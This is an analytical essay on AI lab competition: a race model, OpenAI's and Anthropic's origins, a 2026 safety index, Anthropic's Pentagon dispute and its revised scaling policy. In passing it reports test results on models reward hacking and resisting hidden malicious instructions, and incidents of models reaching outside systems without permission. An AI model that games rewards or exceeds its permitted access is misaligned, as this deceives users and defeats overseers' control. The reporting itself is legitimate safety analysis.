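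Musk founded xAI in 2023, this time to counter OpenAI. He said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but this wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. In March of that year he had both registered xAI and signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The two actions are compatible, since the pause would have applied to everyone, but the pause would also have given a new company time to catch up.

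Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI accused it of becoming "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports OpenAI's reply that Musk had predicted its failure, "started a competitor" and then sued. By then, people who had helped build OpenAI as an alternative to Google had founded two more companies as alternatives to OpenAI itself.

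### Why another competitor can make everyone less careful

Two years before Altman's email, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of this kind of race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

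A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have a probability of 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

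*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. An extra team reduces the safety level because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of getting ahead stays the same. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, giving an 80% risk.

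The risk also depends on what the teams know and on how much capability matters. The table shows results from the model's formulas for *e* = 0.5. At the higher value of *μ*, differences in capability matter more, so a team gains less by neglecting safety.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
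| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More competitors usually mean more risk, but the middle row shows an exception. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. This exception doesn't fit AI very well, because companies publish test results and can compare their models with their rivals'.

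Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same preferences, so their results don't directly cover a newcomer that is more careful than the company it wants to beat. But their model can be extended to include one. A company with no competitors has no reason to hurry, so it chooses total safety and the risk is zero. It is then joined by a newcomer that doesn't mind who wins (*e* = 0), while the first company wants only its own success (*e* = 1). If *μ* is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, the newcomer still takes every precaution, but the first company reduces its safety to about 0.82 to stay ahead. The first company wins two times out of three, and the risk of disaster rises to about 12%.

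The newcomer reduces the risk if the first company is careless and ignores competitors. If that company's safety level is 0.5 whatever anyone else does, the risk is 50% without the newcomer. The newcomer does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.83, which lets it win more often, and the risk falls to about 43%. Altman's case for entering works if Google resembled this careless company, but fails if Google was being cautious and would hurry once it had a serious rival.

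Several of the model's assumptions make competition look worse than it may be. In the model, a lone team faces no pressure from shareholders or foreign governments to hurry. Every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety research also makes products more useful. Only the first AI matters, so a second company can't correct the first one's mistakes. A safe AI also counts as a success even if its owner uses it to rule the world, so the model leaves out the danger that worried Musk most.

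Later research supports the general idea but adds conditions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes unsafe choices to falling behind in a game where people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after each additional round, so players didn't know when it would end. If companies behave in the same way, a successful newcomer makes the companies it overtakes less careful. However, the players had much less to lose than companies do, and no engineers or regulators to restrain them.

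In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms slow down when the danger is growing quickly, but not when it is high and constant, because firms that already face severe risk have little left to protect. If firms doubt that their rivals are rational, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium. This is a problem for any company whose founders believe that the others are reckless.

Competition can also do harm without attracting new money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Even an entrant that took all its staff and computers from rivals could therefore have an entry effect.

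### Whether the new companies sped up the race

OpenAI took much of its early talent from its rivals, or outbid them for it. Sutskever came from Google. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what Google, Facebook and DeepMind were paying or offering to researchers he had hired or wanted to hire. That suggests OpenAI redirected people who would have worked on AI anyway. But the competition raised pay. Altman heard on the day of OpenAI's launch that DeepMind was about to make its researchers large counter-offers, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day.

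Most of the money was new to the field. OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors while it was a nonprofit, according to the company's account in Metz and Ghaffary. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk, who based his view of what OpenAI should spend on its rivals' budgets, wanted to announce $1 billion so that it wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He later said that OpenAI needed billions every year.

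OpenAI also published much of its early research, which other companies could use. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that this openness might be dangerous. Sutskever recognised that OpenAI's work could one day help someone unscrupulous. He replied that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped OpenAI compete for recruits.

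Before they left OpenAI, people who later founded Anthropic contributed a lot to the development of large language models. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They then led the training of GPT-3, one of the first very large language models. Any company with enough money could now see that larger models and more data were worth paying for. However, Anthropic says that the computing power used to train the largest models was already growing tenfold each year in the mid-2010s. At that rate, other researchers would probably have found the same pattern before long.

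The events of 2022 are better evidence, because one company withheld a model while another released one. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in early 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

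Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed capable public chatbots by a few months at most. In that sense, the replacement rate was 0 in the summer of 2022 and close to 1 by the end of the year. Someone who thinks restraint is pointless can cite this example, but OpenAI filled the gap, and Altman and Musk had founded it to be safer than Google.

Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let only limited groups try it. After ChatGPT's success, Google behaved much more like a competitor in a race. It announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars more to OpenAI in January. Google and Amazon later became major investors in Anthropic.

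The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI sped up Google's releases. It is weaker evidence of how quickly Google would have improved its models in private, which may matter more for the worst dangers. Google may also have held LaMDA back to protect its reputation and its search advertising, not because it was especially careful. Even so, Google was the first kind of company in the adapted race model, the kind that reduces its precautions when a rival appears.

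Without OpenAI, another start-up might have released a similar chatbot in 2023 or 2024, since the basic methods were public. OpenAI's entry would then have brought such chatbots forward by a year or two. That lost time still matters if people could have used it to improve safety methods or write laws, but nobody can measure the effect because we can't observe what would have happened without OpenAI.

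Anthropic's own entry had less effect at first, because it held back Claude and generally didn't publish research that would make AI more capable. Critics say this changed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out a claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. Its 2023 statement makes a weaker promise, to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. But the reason it gave for releasing Claude, that the model was no longer far ahead of what the public could already use, doesn't justify releasing a model that leads the field.

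By 2026 Anthropic was clearly ahead in at least one dangerous field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of developers' safety practices, says Anthropic's Mythos system has an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. A company that does something first can argue only that a rival would have done it soon afterwards.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak thought it included too little about how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. He also objected that it left out the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, who would all have strong reasons to speed up. Those incentives have grown, and Zvi mentions in the newsletter *AI #195* that Anthropic was selling its shares to the public that day.

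### The safety practices that Anthropic says it spread

Anthropic replies that its presence made other developers more careful. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards once its models reached certain capability levels. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies added filters like its own against biological weapons. It also says that such policies informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, which require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

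The order of events fits this account, and the policies are similar enough to make some influence likely. But governments were pressing for safety policies in the same months, especially ahead of an international summit in Britain in November 2023, and OpenAI and Google had their own safety researchers. The account is also Anthropic's judgment of its own influence. Anthropic admits that other parts of its plan failed. It had hoped that companies and governments would agree on the danger once models crossed its thresholds, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one.

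According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers, and some have made their promises depend on what competitors do. Reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic may have helped these safety policies spread, but it may also have contributed to their weakening when it rewrote its own in 2026.

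Its research is probably a stronger defence. Other developers can use published safety methods, and Anthropic was right that some of this work requires access to the inside of a large model. But the same work can speed up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers help train a model, began partly as safety research and also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. Anthropic considers the method real safety research and acknowledges its economic value. In the break-even calculation, such research increases both the harm the company prevents and the activity it causes.

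OpenAI's record on regulation is less favourable to the argument. In 2015 Altman promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation". In 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to align its public policy positions with its stated safety commitments, and gave Google DeepMind similar advice. That counts against OpenAI under the conduct test.

### How careful the companies are

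Each founder assumed that the new company would be more careful, or at least less dangerous, than the one before. One way to check is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Scores are on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and a C is 2. The table shows three of the six areas.

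| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
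| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind, and Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI. Both differences support the founders' claims, but each is only about a third of a letter grade. On existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that might escape human control, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same poor grade. xAI, which Musk founded to counter OpenAI, scored 1.63 points lower than OpenAI, and the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

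These grades measure visible safety practices, not the chance of a catastrophe. A company with a C+ isn't necessarily half as dangerous as one with a D, so the scores can't serve as the harm figures in the break-even formula. The institute relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify what companies said about themselves. It didn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose that. Openness raises a company's grade, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and those five have the highest scores.

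The panel that grades the companies includes several researchers with strong concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models, since those customers can add their own safety controls. It also said that leaving safety decisions to a handful of companies behind closed doors was itself a risk. Musk made much the same complaint about Google in 2016.

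Tests of the models themselves give a less consistent ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One test measured reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was processing. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's downloadable models.

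Google thus had both the best result and a very poor one, for different models. Downloadable models generally did worse than closed ones, which supports the fear that some replacements would be much less safe. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia. Good results may reflect a company's technical skill as much as its willingness to give up speed for safety.

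In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without permission. Those are the four highest-rated companies in the index. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so it doesn't include the incidents of that July. Companies that test their models more, or investigate and publish more, will report more incidents, so the number of known incidents isn't a fair measure of carelessness. Companies with more capable models may also have more trouble containing them. But if a developer asks the public to trust it with dangerous AI because its rivals are worse, it has to be able to control its own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both failed to do so.

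The comparison premise also depends on who would take over. If Anthropic closed, many of its customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google, whose grades are only slightly lower, rather than to DeepSeek or Mistral. Because its advantage over OpenAI and Google is small, Anthropic's best argument for staying would then be the research and rules it contributes.

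## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and OpenAI's deal

Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. Yet in February 2026 it refused the US Department of Defense's terms for using its models, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department the same night. Anthropic was already doing the work it refused, so researchers can trace who took it over, how long that took and what the new suppliers agreed to.

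### The missed deadline

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on contract papers the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Only Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, through Palantir, a data-analysis company that the government had approved for secret work.

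US forces used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic executives reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, though Anthropic later denied objecting to the operation. The following week the Pentagon began a programme to try out leading models in combat and intelligence, which required their developers to renegotiate their contracts. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* describes the talks that followed. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either, but would accept no limits beyond those in US law.

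The two sides disagreed about surveillance using data that anyone can legally buy. Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers. It feared that AI would make such collection much more powerful. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*.

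On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 pm that Friday to agree. The Pentagon offered terms that week with some of Anthropic's own wording, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside under them when it saw fit, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, 2026). On Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Anthropic let the deadline pass, and at 5:14 pm Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label bars military contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work, and the government had never before given it to an American firm.

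Sam Altman announced OpenAI's deal a few hours later. According to Cade Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, Altman had started talks with the Pentagon on 25 February and had urged officials not to blacklist Anthropic. The Pentagon had a willing supplier before Anthropic refused, because xAI had agreed on 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, that the military could use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful purposes.

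### How long the switch took

OpenAI declined to say whether its services would replace Anthropic's. In practice, the Pentagon needed just over seven months to stop using Claude.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in early June. Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say how he measured the 90%. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that all work on Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". The military uses Maven, a platform run by Palantir, to organise satellite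 images, drone footage and other intelligence.

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the work said officials had still been using Claude the week before for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several said Claude was part of Maven, which doesn't fit well with Michael's account, although some users may have kept Claude after most had switched. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who now studies military AI at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that these systems "are not just plug and play".

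The military kept using Claude during those months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the deadline, and US forces reportedly used Claude to help identify targets. Because Claude was still in use, the replacement rate for the spring of 2026 is unknown. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off on 27 February, OpenAI's announcement that night would not have filled the gap, since the Pentagon was still testing alternatives in June.

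By October the rate for this work as a whole was probably close to 1. Google had also signed a classified deal, so the Pentagon had three suppliers where it had relied on one. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. But he had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to praise its replacements. A former senior defence official also recalled concern about moving to OpenAI's tools.

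However, this was mostly work that Anthropic had been willing to continue. It had refused only the two uses, and there is no public evidence that any competitor has supplied either. The Pentagon denies wanting them, and most of what it does with these models is secret. The replacement rate for those two uses could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Whether OpenAI's terms were weaker

Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI published some of the wording on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on 2 March after critics found gaps. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's side of the table below comes from press accounts of what it asked for.

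| | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, apart from two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including bulk collection of public data | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. From 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
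| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Models will not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other automated decisions | Not one of its two exceptions | No high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person |
| Intelligence agencies | Not one of its two exceptions | The National Security Agency and others need a new agreement |

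OpenAI's published wording on weapons is weaker than what Anthropic wanted. It forbids only what the rules already forbid, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But current policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban autonomous weapons.

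OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models. They run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety filters, which it can update, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the government's. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so the cloud restriction rules one out. The restriction is a real obstacle but perhaps not a complete one, because cloud systems can also run automated decisions, as Bloomberg Government notes. OpenAI was already involved in a Pentagon drone swarm project, where its models were meant to turn spoken commands into digital instructions.

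The March revision covers the purchased data that Anthropic had worried about, but it still bars only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Legal experts told Metz that the military could collect Americans' data inadvertently while monitoring foreigners, and then analyse it under the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, added that a breach might be hard to spot, and that if OpenAI found one, it could at most cancel the service and sue for damages. Anthropic would have had much the same difficulty enforcing its own wording, since it too would have had to find out what the military was doing in secret. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he said he didn't know.

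Outsiders can't check most of this, because the full contract is secret. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had first promised a fuller explanation of the terms and then told a critic that she was not obliged to share contract language. In September the outlet published a document that described special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version, then retracted that. The Pentagon now says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The version from 27 February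 has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It is comparing its terms with Anthropic's existing contract, while its critics compare them with what Anthropic asked for in February, so both may be right. Neither comparison tests whether OpenAI was less careful than Anthropic would have been if it had given in. Anthropic would then also have been supplying Claude for all lawful purposes, so OpenAI's agreement should be compared with the terms that Anthropic turned down. Those terms are not public, but the Pentagon had refused to ban the bulk collection of public data, and by 2 March it had accepted a limit on purchased data in its agreement with OpenAI. On that point, OpenAI's terms were probably better than the ones Anthropic would have had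 to sign.

Anthropic might still have been the more watchful supplier under the same terms. Its questions about Venezuela suggest it was paying attention, although they also seem to have angered the Pentagon. Less is known about the other two replacements, xAI and Google. xAI, which has a much poorer safety record than OpenAI, accepted the "all lawful uses" standard without announcing any limits like OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract includes a section on oversight, which is also blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents it received, but it was still waiting for their classified agreements, which may contain one.

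OpenAI said it signed because the armed forces needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies. Its published reasons did not include the replacement argument, though it could have said that the military would have relied on Grok if OpenAI had refused too. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and opposed the action against Anthropic. This counts in its favour under the conduct test, since a company that only wanted its rival's business would have had no reason to help the rival win it back. But by signing when it did, OpenAI also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

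### What else the refusal changed

The refusal probably improved OpenAI's terms. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Townhall, and researchers and policy experts publicly criticised the first version of OpenAI's deal. OpenAI revised the deal within three days of announcing it. The critics' clearest complaint was about purchased data, which few people outside the talks would have thought to ask about if Anthropic had quietly signed. In the break-even calculation, such an improvement counts as harm that an actor prevents by leaving, but the replacement argument usually includes only the harm the actor prevents by staying.

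The refusal cost Anthropic less than many people expected. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026) put Anthropic's expected revenue for the year at $18 billion or more, so the full $200 million contract was about 1% of that. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which could have driven away large companies and investors such as Amazon and Google, though legal scholars said he had no power to order that. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. But Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing.

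The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have ruled against one designation and upheld the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the first was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority said that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to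 Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Washington ruling could make future replacements less careful. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. OpenAI says it fully controls its safety filters and can update them, so the same reasoning might apply to the safeguards it considers better than Anthropic's. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security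 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the February dispute and hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in Iran.

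### Google and Project Maven

Google had refused similar work eight years earlier. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, which ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

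By the end of 2019, the press was reporting that Palantir had taken over Google's work on Project Maven. Google had kept working until its contract ended, so the Pentagon had several months to prepare and there may have been no interruption. Project Maven then grew from a way of labelling drone video into the military's main platform for organising intelligence. It is hard to say whether Palantir was less careful than Google would have been. Palantir had fewer doubts about military work, but Google might have built much the same platform if it had stayed.

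Palantir later connected Claude to Maven, so Anthropic joined the companies doing the kind of work Google had given up. Analysts used Claude and other language models to identify possible targets from the platform's images and other data. When Anthropic in turn refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and xAI replaced it there.

In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and the next year it signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Its earlier refusal kept its technology out of one programme for several years, but there is little sign that it slowed the programme. Google might have had more effect if other companies had adopted its principles, though Palantir was unlikely to, because it had built its business on defence and intelligence work.

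### What a determined buyer can show

Both cases support the claim that others will fill the gap when a large buyer wants a service that several companies can provide. China's ban on Australian coal had a similar result, though there the buyer refused to trade. The Pentagon had money, existing contracts with all four AI companies and a policy of accepting no limits beyond the law. Michael now says the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model. It already has several suppliers installed, so the next company to refuse will probably be easier to replace.

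The case doesn't show what would have happened if every leading developer had insisted on the same limits. The Pentagon would have had to accept them, use less capable models or try to force a company to comply. The Pentagon gave OpenAI wording on purchased data that it had refused to give Anthropic, which suggests it might have conceded more to four companies than to one. Metz reports another explanation for the different treatment, that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's politics.

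The episode is even weaker evidence about AI development. Anthropic refused to sell a finished model for certain uses but went on training new ones. Its rivals could step in because they already had models of similar quality, and even then the switch took seven months. If a company stopped training the most advanced models, a rival would need the researchers and computing power to build systems that might not yet exist, and the delay could be much longer.

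This may also be why Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms while arguing that it should not pause development alone. Refusing cost it a small part of its revenue, but it remained among the leading developers and kept the influence that it says justifies staying among them.

The case of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing software flaws, suggests that a system with no close equivalent is much harder to replace. In May 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its networks, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees kept using Mythos models during the dispute.

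## Safety policies that depend on rivals, and the pauses of 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would hold back models it couldn't make safe. It adopted rules that depend on how close its competitors are and how careful they seem. OpenAI had added a narrower rule of the same kind to its own policy in April 2025. Before these changes, both companies had mostly used the replacement argument to explain why they should exist, but they now also use it to decide when they have to stop.

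### What Anthropic used to promise

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic could not train or deploy a more dangerous model until it had stricter safeguards. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It brought in ASL-3 in May 2025, with better protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It left the higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more.

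Even the old promise had an exception, in a footnote to the October 2024 version. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to act. The policy therefore already contained the replacement argument, but Anthropic could use it only in response to a rival's recklessness.

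### What it promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The table compares the two for AI that could take over most of the work of a leading research team.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
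|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse by outsiders | Run ambitious security research projects and improve its tests of its own safeguards | Show that even groups backed by leading states are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model |
| Malicious employees | Keep and analyse records of all critical development work | Show that no insider, including the chief executive, could get significant help with causing one |
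| A model with dangerous goals | Test Claude's behaviour systematically and examine its inner workings | Show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

The middle column lists work and the right-hand column lists results, so Anthropic could do everything it plans and still be unable to show that its model is safe. It does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

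Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that term meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

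The replacement argument fails in these situations because nobody can fill the gap yet if no rival is close behind, and the replacement would be no worse if all the rivals are careful. But a single careless competitor near the frontier cancels both promises, even if it isn't much more dangerous than Anthropic. Anthropic also doesn't have to show that the competitor would replace enough of the lost activity to pass the break-even rate.

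The burden of proof has also moved. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless a rival was behaving recklessly. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and in those cases it can continue.

After readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, the company clarified in April that it could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it, but nobody can hold Anthropic to this statement of intent.

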